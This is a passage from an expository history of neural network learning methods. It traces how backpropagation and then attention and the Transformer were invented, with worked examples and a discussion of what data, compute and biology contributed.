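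Rosenblatt proved that if any set of learnable weights solves a problem, his learning rule will find one. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024), Hinton said that the difficulty was the "if". For example, a single layer of weights can't tell whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are the same. Suppose a unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above 0. To detect matching inputs, it must fire for (0, 0), so b must be above 0, and for (1, 1), so w₁ + w₂ + b must be above 0. The sum of these, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must then be above 0 too. But the unit must not fire for (1, 0) or (0, 1), so neither w₁ + b nor w₂ + b can be above 0, and therefore their sum, which is also w₁ + w₂ + 2b, can't be above 0. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved this limit and stronger ones in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

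A network with a suitable middle layer can do the task easily. The problem was how to train that layer. The backward pass uses the slope of each unit's output, but a unit that only fires or stays silent has a slope of 0 on both sides of its threshold and no slope at the threshold itself, where the output jumps. If we replace the slope of 0.25 in the table with 0, the rate for w becomes 0 however large the error is. Nudging w fails too, because a small change will almost never make the unit switch.

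Rosenblatt's 1962 book has a chapter on a "back-propagating error-correction procedure", in which he used rules of thumb to invent error signals for the middle layer. He found that learning became unstable unless the first layer changed much more slowly than the second. The later method has the same name and general aim, but it calculates the error signals differently.

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff came closer. Their ADALINE, built around 1960, was a single unit that learned patterns on a 4-by-4 grid of switches. They compared the right answer with the unit's total before it reached the threshold, and read the difference off a voltmeter. Because that total changes smoothly, they could change each weight in proportion to the error times the input, which is the calculation for v in the table. This is gradient descent, which changes every weight in the direction that reduces the error. But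 when they built two-layer networks, they kept the threshold between the layers and couldn't find a rule to train both. Widrow later said in *Talking Nets*, an interview collection by James Anderson and Edward Rosenfeld, that his group "would have given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation.

He was right to say that the method could not have worked with the pioneers' sharp thresholds. He also said that nobody then knew about smooth units, which is not quite right. Rosenblatt included a section on units with continuous outputs in his book, and proved a version of his theorem for them. The pioneers could have used a smooth unit in the middle layer, so the step function alone doesn't explain why they didn't try gradient descent with one.

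Beliefs about the brain are part of the answer. Widrow recalled that he urged Rosenblatt to drop the random first layer, and that Rosenblatt insisted on keeping it because he thought the retina was built that way. But Widrow used thresholds too, even though he said he was trying to do engineering rather than copy nature. His doctoral work had been on turning smooth signals into discrete steps, and many of his contemporaries thought of a neural network as a device for computing yes-or-no functions, as a digital computer does. Biology and computing both encouraged people to think in binary terms, and it's hard to say which did more harm.

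### Rockets and rounding errors

Schmidhuber's survey traces backpropagation to work on how to steer a system towards a goal, by Henry Kelley in 1960, Arthur Bryson in 1961 and Stuart Dreyfus in 1962. Control engineers had no reason to limit themselves to ones and zeros.

Suppose a spacecraft coasts for 100 seconds, and the pilot can fire the engine briefly at any point. A push at second 10 moves the arrival point nine times as far as the same push at second 90, because the craft then drifts off its old course for 90 seconds instead of 10. Gravity and drag make the effects harder to work out. The engineer could find them by nudging, which means simulating the whole flight again for each possible push. It takes less computation to start from the miss at the end and work backwards one moment at a time.

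Let s be the craft's state at one moment, u the thrust, and f(s, u) the state at the next moment. If λ′ is the rate at which the final miss changes with the next state, then

λ = λ′ × (rate at which f changes with s)

effect of thrust = λ′ × (rate at which f changes with u)

Each moment of the flight corresponds to a layer of the network, the thrust to a weight, and λ to the error signal. An engineer who knew this method would have needed to invent little more to train a network of smooth units.

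Seppo Linnainmaa wanted to know how much rounding errors affect the result of a long calculation. A computer keeps only so many digits of each number, so such a calculation contains many tiny errors. Measuring their effect again means finding how one final number depends on thousands of earlier ones, and working backwards gives all the answers in one pass. In *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012), Andreas Griewank reports Linnainmaa's recollection that the idea came to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park in 1970. Griewank adds that Gerardi Ostrowski had discovered and used the technique about five years earlier.

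### Werbos, Hebb and Freud

Paul Werbos wanted to build something like a brain. He writes in *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence* that a book by the psychologist Donald Hebb inspired him in 1964. Hebb suggested that intelligence might emerge from billions of neurons that all follow one simple learning rule. Werbos spent much of the 1960s trying to make this work and failed. He concluded that Hebb's kind of rule only measures which things tend to occur together, which isn't enough for good predictions or decisions.

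By 1972 he had a design with three parts. An "Action" network chose what to do, a "Model" network predicted what would happen, and a "Critic" network estimated how good the resulting situation was in the long run. To improve the Action network, he had to know how much a small change in each of its weights would change the Critic's estimate, through everything in between. He worked out and proved a version of the chain rule that calculates these effects exactly, for neural networks and for any other large smooth system.

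Werbos credits the idea to Sigmund Freud, though the evidence for this is mostly his own word. On his reading, Freud held that if A causes B, a forward link develops from A to B, and an emotional charge on B then flows back to A in proportion to the charge and the strength of the link. This closely matches one step of the calculation. In the table, the output's signal of −0.8 flows back through a link of strength 0.4 and becomes −0.32. But Freud's rule leaves out the slope of the hidden unit, and without it the rate for w would be four times too large. Werbos had also studied control theory for his master's degree and knew the mathematics of optimal decisions, so Freud was almost certainly not his only guide.

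Werbos told Anderson and Rosenfeld that Harvard was unimpressed. One doubter on his committee was Larry Ho. Some people now credit Ho and Bryson with inventing backpropagation. Werbos then went to Minsky for support. He showed him recordings from a physiology textbook in which neurons fired in volleys of varying strength, and argued that the strength of a volley could justify a smooth unit. Minsky answered that everybody knew a neuron produced ones and zeros, and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise.

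Minsky was doubtful partly because he had once built a "jitters" machine that learned by nudging its settings, and it had not worked. According to Werbos, the machine found the rate of change for only one setting in each cycle, whereas backpropagation finds the rates for all of them, so its advantage grows with the number of settings.

Werbos's committee said his paper on backpropagation alone was too simple for a Harvard doctorate. He earned the degree in 1974 with help from Karl Deutsch, a political scientist whose theory of nationalism ten graduate students had failed to fit to real data. The standard statistical method ran too slowly, so Werbos programmed backpropagation instead. The method also became a command in a statistics program used at MIT.

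Werbos's thesis was called *Beyond Regression*, and its full title mentioned the behavioural sciences but not neural networks. He took a copy to Laveen Kanal, an expert on pattern recognition, who left it unread on his desk and later wondered whether he would have read it under a different title. Werbos did not manage to publish the method in a form that reached neural network researchers until about 1982.

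### Rumelhart's rule and Hinton's objections

In an interview published by AIhub, Sejnowski remembered the people at a 1979 neural network workshop in San Diego as "a bunch of isolated researchers". One of them was David Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego. In *Interview with David E. Rumelhart* (Anderson and Rosenfeld, 1993), he said that after reading *Perceptrons* he kept wondering why nobody could train more than one layer.

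Rumelhart started from Widrow and Hoff's learning rule, known as the delta rule. He could work out how to extend it to hidden units if they simply passed on the weighted sum of their inputs, so he derived the rule on that assumption and then put sigmoids in. The result was the "generalised delta rule", which is backpropagation. He recognised it as gradient descent only afterwards. Hinton, who was working with him, dates the idea to early 1982 in the course interview and to 1981 in the book *Architects of Intelligence*. In both, Hinton gives Rumelhart the main credit and says that he himself and Ronald Williams helped to work it out.

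Hinton at first told Rumelhart that backpropagation wouldn't work, because two hidden units that start with identical weights to the same units receive the same error signals, make the same changes and so remain copies of each other. Small random starting weights remove this problem. Hinton then objected that gradient descent would get stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small change makes the error worse even though much better weights exist. He also ran one experiment, hoping that a network would relearn old material unusually fast, but it didn't and he lost interest.

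He preferred the Boltzmann machine, which he invented with Sejnowski. Its units are on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on their weighted inputs, and its connections work in both directions. It learns by comparing its behaviour when it sees data with its behaviour when it runs freely:

change in wᵢⱼ = ε × (pᵢⱼ with data − pᵢⱼ running freely)

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of the time that units i and j are both on, and ε is the step size. Each connection needs information only about the two units it joins, and no separate error signals travel backwards. Hinton recalled thinking that this must be how the brain works, and he still calls it his most beautiful invention.

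The Boltzmann machine's great weakness was noise. Suppose two units are both on 50 percent of the time with data and 48 percent of the time without. After 100 samples of each condition, the measured difference is typically off by about 7 percentage points, more than three times the true difference of 2 points. Reducing the typical error to 0.5 points takes about 20,000 samples of each. Hinton spent more than a year trying to improve the machine. Sometimes it learned well for a while and then got worse, and it took him weeks to find out why. As the weights grew, the machine stopped settling properly and got trapped in local minima, a problem he had expected backpropagation to have.

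Hinton told Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that he withdrew as an author of a book he was writing with Rumelhart because he thought backpropagation was "a silly idea" compared with Boltzmann machines. Even Rumelhart was lukewarm about backpropagation. At a meeting in Pittsburgh in 1983, he had slides ready on it and on another learning method, and chose to present the other method. When he and a colleague built a program that learned the past tenses of verbs, they avoided needing a hidden layer by designing better input features by hand.

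Simulations changed their minds. Sejnowski tried backpropagation soon after Rumelhart showed it to him in 1983, and found it about ten times faster than a Boltzmann machine and more accurate if he let it run. In 1984 Hinton gave backpropagation another chance and asked his students for a volunteer to program it. They all refused, because it needed neurons to send each other real numbers, such as 0.37, and they thought neurons could send only bits. Hinton wrote the program himself in a weekend.

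Hinton nearly gave up again. His first test used a network with eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs. One input was on at a time, and the network had to switch on the matching output. A Boltzmann machine can do this only by giving each input its own binary code, such as 011, in the hidden units. Hinton looked for these codes, didn't find them and decided that backpropagation wasn't much good, but then he checked the error and found that it was zero.

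### What the 1986 paper showed

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the method in under four pages of *Nature* and reported on two main tasks. Both tested whether hidden units would discover useful features that nobody had built in.

In one task, the network had to decide whether a row of six zeros and ones read the same in both directions. It had two hidden units and learned the task after 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows. If the weights into one hidden unit are 1, 2, 4, −4, −2 and −1, the row 101101 gives 1 + 4 − 4 − 1 = 0, as does every other symmetrical row. An asymmetrical row never gives 0, because no two left halves have the same total. The other hidden unit had the same weights with opposite signs, so together the two units detected every asymmetrical row. Because the network had trained on every possible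 row, the task couldn't test how it would do on new ones.

The other task tested the network on new examples. Hinton's team made two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. They turned the trees into 104 statements such as "Colin has-aunt Jennifer", and the network had to supply the third term from the first two. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the statements, it also got the other four right.

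Four examples make a very small test, since a network that was right half the time would get all four right once in 16 attempts. (Hinton remembered eight test examples when he spoke to Mitchell, but the paper has four.) The hidden units were better evidence. Each person had a separate input unit, so the inputs didn't show who was Italian or who was whose parent. Yet after training, one hidden unit separated the English from the Italians, another encoded each person's generation, and a third encoded their branch of the family.

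Hinton guessed that the psychologist Stuart Sutherland would referee the paper, so he went to explain it to him at length beforehand. Sutherland was impressed that anyone could interpret these features, and Hinton thinks this is why *Nature* accepted the paper. Hinton now calls the program a "tiny language model", because today's chatbots also learn features for words by predicting the next word.

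Rumelhart and colleagues also addressed the worry that networks would get stuck in poor local minima. They reported that this happened very rarely across many tasks, and only when a network had barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few more connections seemed to create paths around these minima. Hinton said in the Edinburgh interview that people had believed in the problem for years without testing whether it happened. Rumelhart and colleagues fully accepted another objection, that the procedure in its current form was "not a plausible model of learning in brains".

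### Priority and influence

Hinton says it isn't clear what people mean by backpropagation, and who found it first depends on which part is meant. Leibniz found the chain rule, and control engineers were applying it backwards through a sequence of steps by the early 1960s. Linnainmaa described an efficient way to apply it to long computer calculations in general. Werbos seems to have been the first to work out the full method with neural networks in mind.

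The Japanese mathematician Shun'ichi Amari may also have found backpropagation, but this is disputed. Rumelhart was willing to believe that Amari had found the method in the late 1960s and done nothing with it. Werbos says Amari only suggested that derivatives might be used, thought this was unlikely to work, and gave no procedure for calculating them across a network.

Influence is a separate matter.

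| Who | Starting point | First use | Influence on neural network research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus, 1960–62 | Steering | Control problems | Apparently none on Rumelhart |
| Linnainmaa, 1970 | Rounding errors | Estimating those errors | Little, since his thesis was in Finnish and hardly anyone cited it before the 2010s |
| Werbos, 1971–74 | A brain-like learning system | Political forecasting | Little before the 1980s |
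| Rumelhart, about 1982 | The delta rule | Small test networks | Very large after 1986 |

The *Nature* paper has four references, none of them to Werbos, Linnainmaa or control theory, but it does say that David Parker and Yann LeCun had found variants independently. Rumelhart told Anderson and Rosenfeld that perhaps his group should have searched harder for earlier work, but that they hadn't known there was any. Hinton says it is "completely wrong" to call him the inventor. His own claim, which seems fair, is to have shown that the method could learn good representations.

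No single person was essential to the invention. LeCun published his variant in 1985, so without Rumelhart's group the field would probably have had the method within about three years. The family trees demonstration and Hinton's visit to Sutherland might have come later. Werbos had a working method in the early 1970s, but he had no demonstration that interested people who built neural networks, and his method made almost no difference to them for ten years.

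### Data, compute and biology at each stage

Rumelhart, Werbos and Linnainmaa found backpropagation by reasoning, which needed no data and essentially no compute. But they drew on earlier work. Rumelhart built on a rule that Widrow and Hoff had tested in hardware, and he knew from Minsky and Papert exactly what a single-layer network couldn't do.

The data for the demonstration would fit on a page or two, and training took little compute. The symmetry network had 17 adjustable numbers. At about six operations per number for each row of data, training it took about 9 million operations. Hinton's 1986 computer, which did 100,000 operations a second, would have needed a minute and a half. The family-tree network, with about 600 adjustable numbers, would have taken an hour and a half, or twelve days if each number had been nudged separately to measure its effect.

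The computers of 1970 were fast enough to run backpropagation on these two tasks, although Minsky suggested in 1991 that they were perhaps too slow for the method. A large machine of the early 1960s did roughly as many operations a second as Hinton's did in 1986, so Rosenblatt or Widrow could have run the symmetry test if they had thought of backpropagation. Computer time was hard to get, though. When Hinton arrived in Edinburgh in 1972, about 40 researchers shared one computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, and he remembers a small neural network occupying it for hours. Werbos took computer courses at Harvard partly for the computer time that came with them.

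Cheaper compute also helped because researchers are less likely to test an idea they believe is wrong when they struggle to get an hour on a shared machine. People had argued about local minima for years, and they settled the question by running networks and looking at the error. Hinton misjudged backpropagation at least three times, and twice a simulation showed him he was wrong.

Biology's influence was mixed, and mostly bad. It wasn't needed to find the mathematics, which control engineers and Linnainmaa worked out without it. It did supply the idea of a neural network, and Werbos, Rumelhart and Hinton were working on learning because they wanted to understand the mind. But the pioneers avoided smooth units because they thought of neurons as all-or-none. That view was also one reason Minsky turned Werbos down, and one reason Hinton's students refused a share in one of the most influential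 papers in the field. Hinton also lost more than a year to the Boltzmann machine, which looked more like a brain.

Guidance from the brain could have helped if the biology had been right. Real neurons fire in volleys of varying strength, as the recordings that Werbos took to Minsky showed, and anyone who had taken that seriously would have used smooth units from the start. But in 1970 the accepted view was that neurons were all-or-none, and engineers who looked to biology for guidance were likely to find that view, so advice to follow the brain would not have helped them much.

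Data and compute mattered most for getting useful results from backpropagation. The first such result came early, because computing time was scarce. Deutsch's forecasting model was too slow to fit by the usual method, and backpropagation saved time. Neural networks, however, needed faster computers. Hinton says that by about 1993 computers were a hundred times faster than his 1986 machine and the method had become easy to use, but it took almost twenty more years to succeed on ordinary photographs.

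He told Mitchell that in 1986 he and his colleagues thought they had solved everything, and that in a sense they had, because what they lacked was more data and compute. But he also lists better units, better ways to prevent overfitting, and the Transformer among the things that were missing. The Transformer was first published 31 years after the *Nature* paper.

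## How the Transformer was designed and tested

The Transformer came out of research on machine translation. In 2014 the newest translation programs consisted of two recurrent networks. An encoder read the source sentence one word at a time and turned it into a vector, a list of numbers. A decoder then turned the vector into a sentence in the other language, also one word at a time. The vector was the same length for every sentence, so it could hold less information about each word of a long one. These programs were also slow to train. A recurrent network can't process a word until it has finished the previous one, so it leaves much of a graphics card's capacity to do thousands of multiplications at once unused. Researchers addressed the problem with long sentences in 2014 and the slow training in 2017.

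### Attention in 2014

Kyunghyun Cho, a young researcher in Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, had no background in translation. According to SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*, he took it up because Bengio suggested it. Cho and others soon found that translations got rapidly worse as sentences got longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio attributed this to the fixed vector and proposed a way around it.

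Their encoder keeps a separate vector hⱼ for every source word j. Before the decoder writes a word, a small extra network gives each source word a score rⱼ for how relevant it is at that point. The program turns the scores into weights and passes the decoder a weighted average of the word vectors:

αⱼ = e^(rⱼ) / Σ e^(rₖ)

c = Σ αⱼhⱼ

The first formula, called softmax, makes the weights add up to 1 and gives most of the weight to the highest scores. The program calculates new weights for each word it writes. Because every step is smooth, backpropagation can train the scoring network along with the rest, and nobody has to specify which French word goes with which English one. When the trained network translated "European Economic Area" into French, which puts the noun first, the weight went to "Area", then "Economic", then "European".

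The team trained networks with and without attention on the same 348 million words of English and French text. In the main comparison, each network trained for about four and a half days on one graphics card of the same model. The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8, and helped most with long sentences. In a sentence about doctors' rights in hospitals, the network with attention correctly translated "based on his status as a health care worker", but the network without it translated the phrase as "based on his state of health".

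The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of attention, because the attention network also had a second encoder that read the sentence backwards. After ten and a half days of training, the network scored 28.5, while Moses, a conventional program that worked with phrases, scored 33.3. The network scored slightly higher than Moses only on sentences without rare words, because its vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language.

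*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) described a model that scored 34.8 BLEU on English to French without attention. Like earlier models, it compressed each sentence into one fixed-length vector, but it used LSTMs with several layers, and Sutskever, Vinyals and Le reported no difficulty with long sentences. Reversing the source sentence helped a good deal. A deeper network and reversed input could therefore overcome much of the limitation of using a single vector, and in 2014 it wasn't obvious that attention was the better solution.

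The closest earlier work that Bahdanau and colleagues mention is a 2013 program by Alex Graves that turned typed text into handwriting. It also weighted parts of its input, but it could only move forwards through the text, which is a severe limitation when translating between languages that order their words differently. Their paper cites no research on the brain. It mostly describes the method as a search for relevant words, and introduces "attention" as an intuitive way to think about the method.

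### Attention without recurrence

The 2014 design used attention but kept its recurrent networks, so it still had to process words one at a time. By 2017 other groups had replaced recurrence with convolution, which can process all positions at once. But each convolution covers only a few neighboring words, so information from a distant word has to pass through several layers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, used attention alone to move information between words. In their Transformer, the words of a sentence attend to each other, which researchers call self-attention.

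The network multiplies each word's vector by three learned sets of weights to get three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine the attention weights, and the values are what the network averages. If Q, K and V are tables with one row for each word, the output is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where QKᵀ is the table of scores for every query against every key, and d is the length of a key.

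In the words "river bank flooded", "bank" could mean a riverside or a business. If the query for "bank" is (2, 1, 0, 1) and the key for "river" is (2, 0, 1, 0), the program scores "river" by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results, which gives 4. The keys have four numbers, so √d is 2.

| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
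| bank | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (4, 4) |
| flooded | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (6, 0) |

The new vector for "bank" is 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.24 × (4, 4) + 0.09 × (6, 0), or about (8.2, 1.0). If the first number stands for water and the second for money, "bank" started with equal amounts of each and now clearly means the riverside. The numbers in a trained network rarely have such clear meanings. The program computes new vectors for "river" and "flooded" in the same way and at the same time, using each word's own query.

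Without the division by 2, "river" would have received a weight of 0.87. Longer keys tend to make the weights more uneven, because each score adds up more products, and for random numbers the typical size of the total grows in proportion to √d. When one weight is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, the softmax has almost no slope, so the gradients that backpropagation passes through it are very small. The all-or-none units of the 1960s posed a similar problem.

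A single average can blur together different kinds of information about a word, such as which adjective describes it and which verb it belongs to. The Transformer therefore runs eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head uses keys of 64 numbers instead of 512, so all eight together take about as much computation as one full-sized head. When Vaswani and colleagues inspected a trained network, they found heads that connected "making" with "more difficult" later in the sentence, and two that apparently identified what "its" referred to.

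The formula ignores word order, so shuffling the rows of the table above leaves the vector for "bank" unchanged. The team fixed this by giving each position p its own vector and adding it to the vector of the word there. The position vector consists of sines and cosines with different wavelengths, which together identify a position as the hands of a clock identify a time. The fastest pair is (sin p, cos p), which is (0.84, 0.54) at position 1 and (0.91, −0.42) at position 2. The slowest pair repeats only after about 63,000 positions.

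If the decoder could attend to later words in the target sentence during training, it would copy the answer. The program therefore sets the scores of later words to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The decoder can then be trained to predict all the words of the sentence in parallel. A trained Transformer still has to write translations one word at a time.

### Why the design suits parallel chips

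A self-attention layer processes a sentence of any length in the same small number of consecutive steps, whereas a recurrent layer takes one step per word. Self-attention also connects distant words directly, which avoids the long chain of steps that made error signals shrink in the recurrent networks Hochreiter analysed.

Vaswani and colleagues also claimed that self-attention needs less arithmetic than recurrence. For n words and vectors of d numbers, they estimated roughly n²d multiplications for self-attention and nd² for recurrence. With 30 words and vectors of 512 numbers, that's about 460,000 against 7.9 million. But their formula leaves out the multiplications that produce the queries, keys and values, which also grow as nd². For ordinary sentences, then, the design reduces waiting much more than it reduces arithmetic. Very long texts require a lot of computation, because doubling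 the number of words quadruples the number of scores.

Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's designers, told The Batch's *AI Transformed* that he had been frustrated with LSTMs, especially with how they used the hardware. He said that on today's chips, arithmetic is fast and moving data is slow. When a chip multiplies a single vector by a table of weights, it spends 99 percent of the time reading the weights. A recurrent network has to read them again for every word, whereas a Transformer in training can read them once and apply them to all the words in a sentence. Recurrent networks can use each reading for more words by processing many sentences together, but the chip's memory limits how many will fit. Shazeer knew what the chips were good at and designed for it, whereas the ideas Hooker described won because they happened to suit the hardware.

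### The translation experiments

The team trained the Transformer on two standard collections of translated sentences, with 4.5 million pairs for English and German and 36 million for English and French. They did all the training on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 graphics cards. The base model had 65 million parameters and took 12 hours to train, while the big model had 213 million and took three and a half days.

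| Program | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | Training FLOP, German | Training FLOP, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S (convolution) | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, several networks combined | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

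On German, even the base model beat every earlier program, with a seventh of the compute that Google's LSTM system had used. On French it lost to all the rivals in the paper's comparison, and the team needed the big model to get ahead. (The paper's abstract and results table give the big model 41.8, but a sentence in the text gives 41.0, which would put it just behind the best combined networks.)

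The compute figures are rough, because the team multiplied training time by the number of chips and an estimate of each chip's speed. A bigger weakness is that the rival groups had used different training methods. The Transformer was trained with a carefully chosen schedule for the step size. The team also raised its BLEU scores with a technique that trains the network to give its answers slightly less probability. The team didn't report training a recurrent network in the same way, so the results show that the Transformer and its training methods together did better than earlier systems, but not how much of the improvement came from dropping recurrence.

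To find out which parts of the Transformer's design mattered, "Attention Is All You Need" changed one or two features of the base model at a time and tested each version on a separate set of German translations.

| Version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Base model (6 layers, 8 heads) | 25.8 |
| 1 head | 24.9 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| 2 layers | 23.7 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
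| Learned position vectors instead of sines and cosines | 25.7 |
| Big model, trained for longer | 26.4 |

Dropout, which Hinton's group had used in AlexNet five years earlier, helped slightly more than having eight heads instead of one. The network did about as well when it learned its own position vectors as when it used sines and cosines. The paper reports no repeat runs, so a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 may be due to chance. Every version tested used attention, so these tests don't measure how much attention itself helped.

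In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that training every model in the Transformer paper took a total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Transformer team's estimates for the two big models alone add up to 4.6 × 10¹⁹, but they assume that the chips ran close to full speed the whole time, which they probably didn't. Counting about six operations per parameter for each token gives almost exactly Barnett's total.

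The gaming card in Our World in Data's figures could do 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in about two weeks. GPT-4's training took about 500,000 times as much, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the estimate that Byrnes uses. The real gap between the research and GPT-4's training is smaller, because Barnett could count only experiments that the team published. He calls his figures a lower bound on the compute that researchers actually used. An invention could require less, because researchers with less compute would probably have run smaller experiments and given up sooner on those that looked unpromising.

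### Who did what

Vaswani and colleagues describe who did what in a footnote, where they state that all eight contributed equally and are listed in random order. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and began the work of testing the idea. He had already co-written one of the few earlier papers that used attention without a recurrent network, published in 2016. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first Transformers. Noam Shazeer proposed the division by √d, the multiple heads and the way of marking positions. Niki Parmar built and tested "countless model variants", and Llion Jones tried others and wrote the first version of the code. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent "countless long days" replacing that code, which greatly improved the results and sped up the research.

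The main idea came from reasoning. The team knew why recurrent networks were slow and had trouble connecting distant words, and attention offered a solution to both problems. The division by √d also involved some reasoning, but it began with another group's experiments, which had found that this simple kind of scoring did worse than the small scoring network of 2014 when keys were long. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores were the cause and supported this with a short calculation. There was also a theoretical argument that the sines and cosines would make it easy for a network to learn relative positions, but they turned out not to matter in the tests.

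The team settled most of the rest by trial and error. For example, nobody had a formula for the right number of heads, but they found that one was too few and 32 were too many. At a panel discussion hosted by NVIDIA, Jones recalled that the team had begun "throwing bits of the model away" to see how much worse it would get, and that they were surprised when it got better. They realised from this that attention was the most important part, which gave them the title of their paper.

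Gomez said on the same panel that the team had wanted from the first day to build something that could handle any kind of data, and the paper ends with plans for images, audio and video. The public announcement, *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), made the narrower claim that the design was particularly well suited to understanding language.

Shazeer also compared recurrent networks to steam engines and the Transformer to internal combustion. He told the panel that people could have had the industrial revolution with steam engines alone, but that it would have been "a pain", and that things went far better with internal combustion. So one of the Transformer's inventors thinks of it as helpful rather than necessary, which is close to what Morris argues about the LSTM.

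### A relative of attention from 1991

In 1991 Schmidhuber published a design in which a "slow" network learns to change the weights of a second, "fast" network while it reads a sequence. The fast weights serve as a short-term memory. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed that one version of this design is mathematically very close to linear attention, which omits the usual softmax and needs less computation.

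In the 1991 version, the slow network produces two vectors at every step. The program multiplies each number in one vector by each number in the other and adds the products to a table of fast weights. It reads this memory by multiplying the table by the current input.

The three-word example shows the connection. Without the softmax and the division by 2, attention gives "bank" the vector 4 × (10, 0) + 2 × (4, 4) + 0 × (6, 0), which is (48, 8). To get there with fast weights, multiply each number in a word's value by each number in its key, and add up the tables for the three words:

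| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Multiplying the rows by the query (2, 1, 0, 1) gives 40 + 4 + 0 + 4 = 48 and 0 + 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, the same answer. The program only has to store the eight numbers in the rows, however long the text is. A Transformer with vectors of this size would have to store six numbers for every word.

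A close relative of attention therefore existed 26 years before the Transformer, but it lacked the data and compute of 2017 and was far less successful. This is about the closest the history comes to a natural experiment, and it supports the view that scale was missing. Judging by Hinton's account of the machines he used, a researcher's computer did roughly 10 million operations a second in 1993. At that speed, training the base Transformer would have taken about 10,000 years.

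The 1991 design also differed from the Transformer in ways other than scale. It had no softmax to concentrate the weight on a few words, and it used the raw input where a Transformer uses a separate query. Its memory had a fixed size, so new entries interfered with old ones once it filled up. The Transformer's designers could also use several inventions that nobody had in 1991, such as dropout and the residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output and so gives error signals a direct path through a deep network.

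Schlag and colleagues ran tests that isolate some of these differences. In an artificial memory task with keys of 64 numbers, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 stored pairs and ordinary attention at about 500. In a translation test, they compared a Transformer of the 2017 design with a copy that used a linear version of softmax, training both the same way. The standard model scored 27.7 BLEU and the linear one 26.8.

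With modern data, chips and supporting parts, the older kind of memory performs fairly close to ordinary attention, so its weaknesses explain little of the 26-year delay. The test can't show how much of the delay came from a lack of scale and how much from a lack of supporting parts, because both models had modern versions of each. It also slightly overstates how well the 1991 design would do, since the linear model had separate queries and kept its attention weights adding up to 1.

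The fixed memory mattered more in another test, in which the models processed long Wikipedia articles without clearing their memory and predicted each next word. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that remain likely candidates for the next one, so lower is better. The linear model did badly, with a perplexity above 260. When the researchers changed it to look up what it had already stored under a key and correct that, instead of only adding to it, the perplexity fell to 29.4. This correction is a form of Widrow and Hoff's delta rule from 1960, so at least one useful improvement could have been made in 1991.

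Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the mathematics is easy to check. It shows that the two designs are similar, not that one led to the other. Vaswani and colleagues cite the 2014 work on attention but none of the papers on fast weights, although another group had pointed out a connection between attention and fast weights in 2016.

### What each stage needed

Researchers developed attention because translation programs broke down on long sentences. Small artificial tasks had been enough to develop the LSTM, but this failure became visible only after people had trained translation programs on enough text to handle short sentences. Data and compute therefore contributed to the invention of attention, though they had hardly contributed to that of backpropagation.

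The Transformer's designers wanted to get rid of recurrence in 2017 mainly because it left parallel chips idle. Someone with a 1991 workstation, which did one thing at a time, would have had much less reason to try. Fast chips also made the designers' trial and error possible. One variant of the base model took 12 hours to train. On a machine a hundred times slower it would have taken 50 days, and Niki Parmar, one of the designers, could not have tested nearly as many variants.

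The paper that introduced the Transformer also showed that it was useful, because the team tested it on translation, a task that people already cared about. The Transformer didn't need a huge dataset to work. Vaswani and colleagues also trained one to analyse the grammar of English sentences, using only about 40,000 examples. It scored 91.3 out of 100, compared with 88.3 for an earlier recurrent network and 91.7 for the best program trained on the same examples. With about 17 million further sentences, the Transformer reached 92.7. Chatbots based on it came later and needed far more data and compute.

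Biology contributed very little to the Transformer beyond the general idea of a neural network. The designers removed the feature that looked most like the brain, as the Transmitter essay points out. Fast weights, an older design, have closer ties to neuroscience, though these didn't help them catch on. Schlag and colleagues trace the idea to a 1981 proposal about fast-changing connections between neurons, and its way of storing pairs to Hebb's learning rule.

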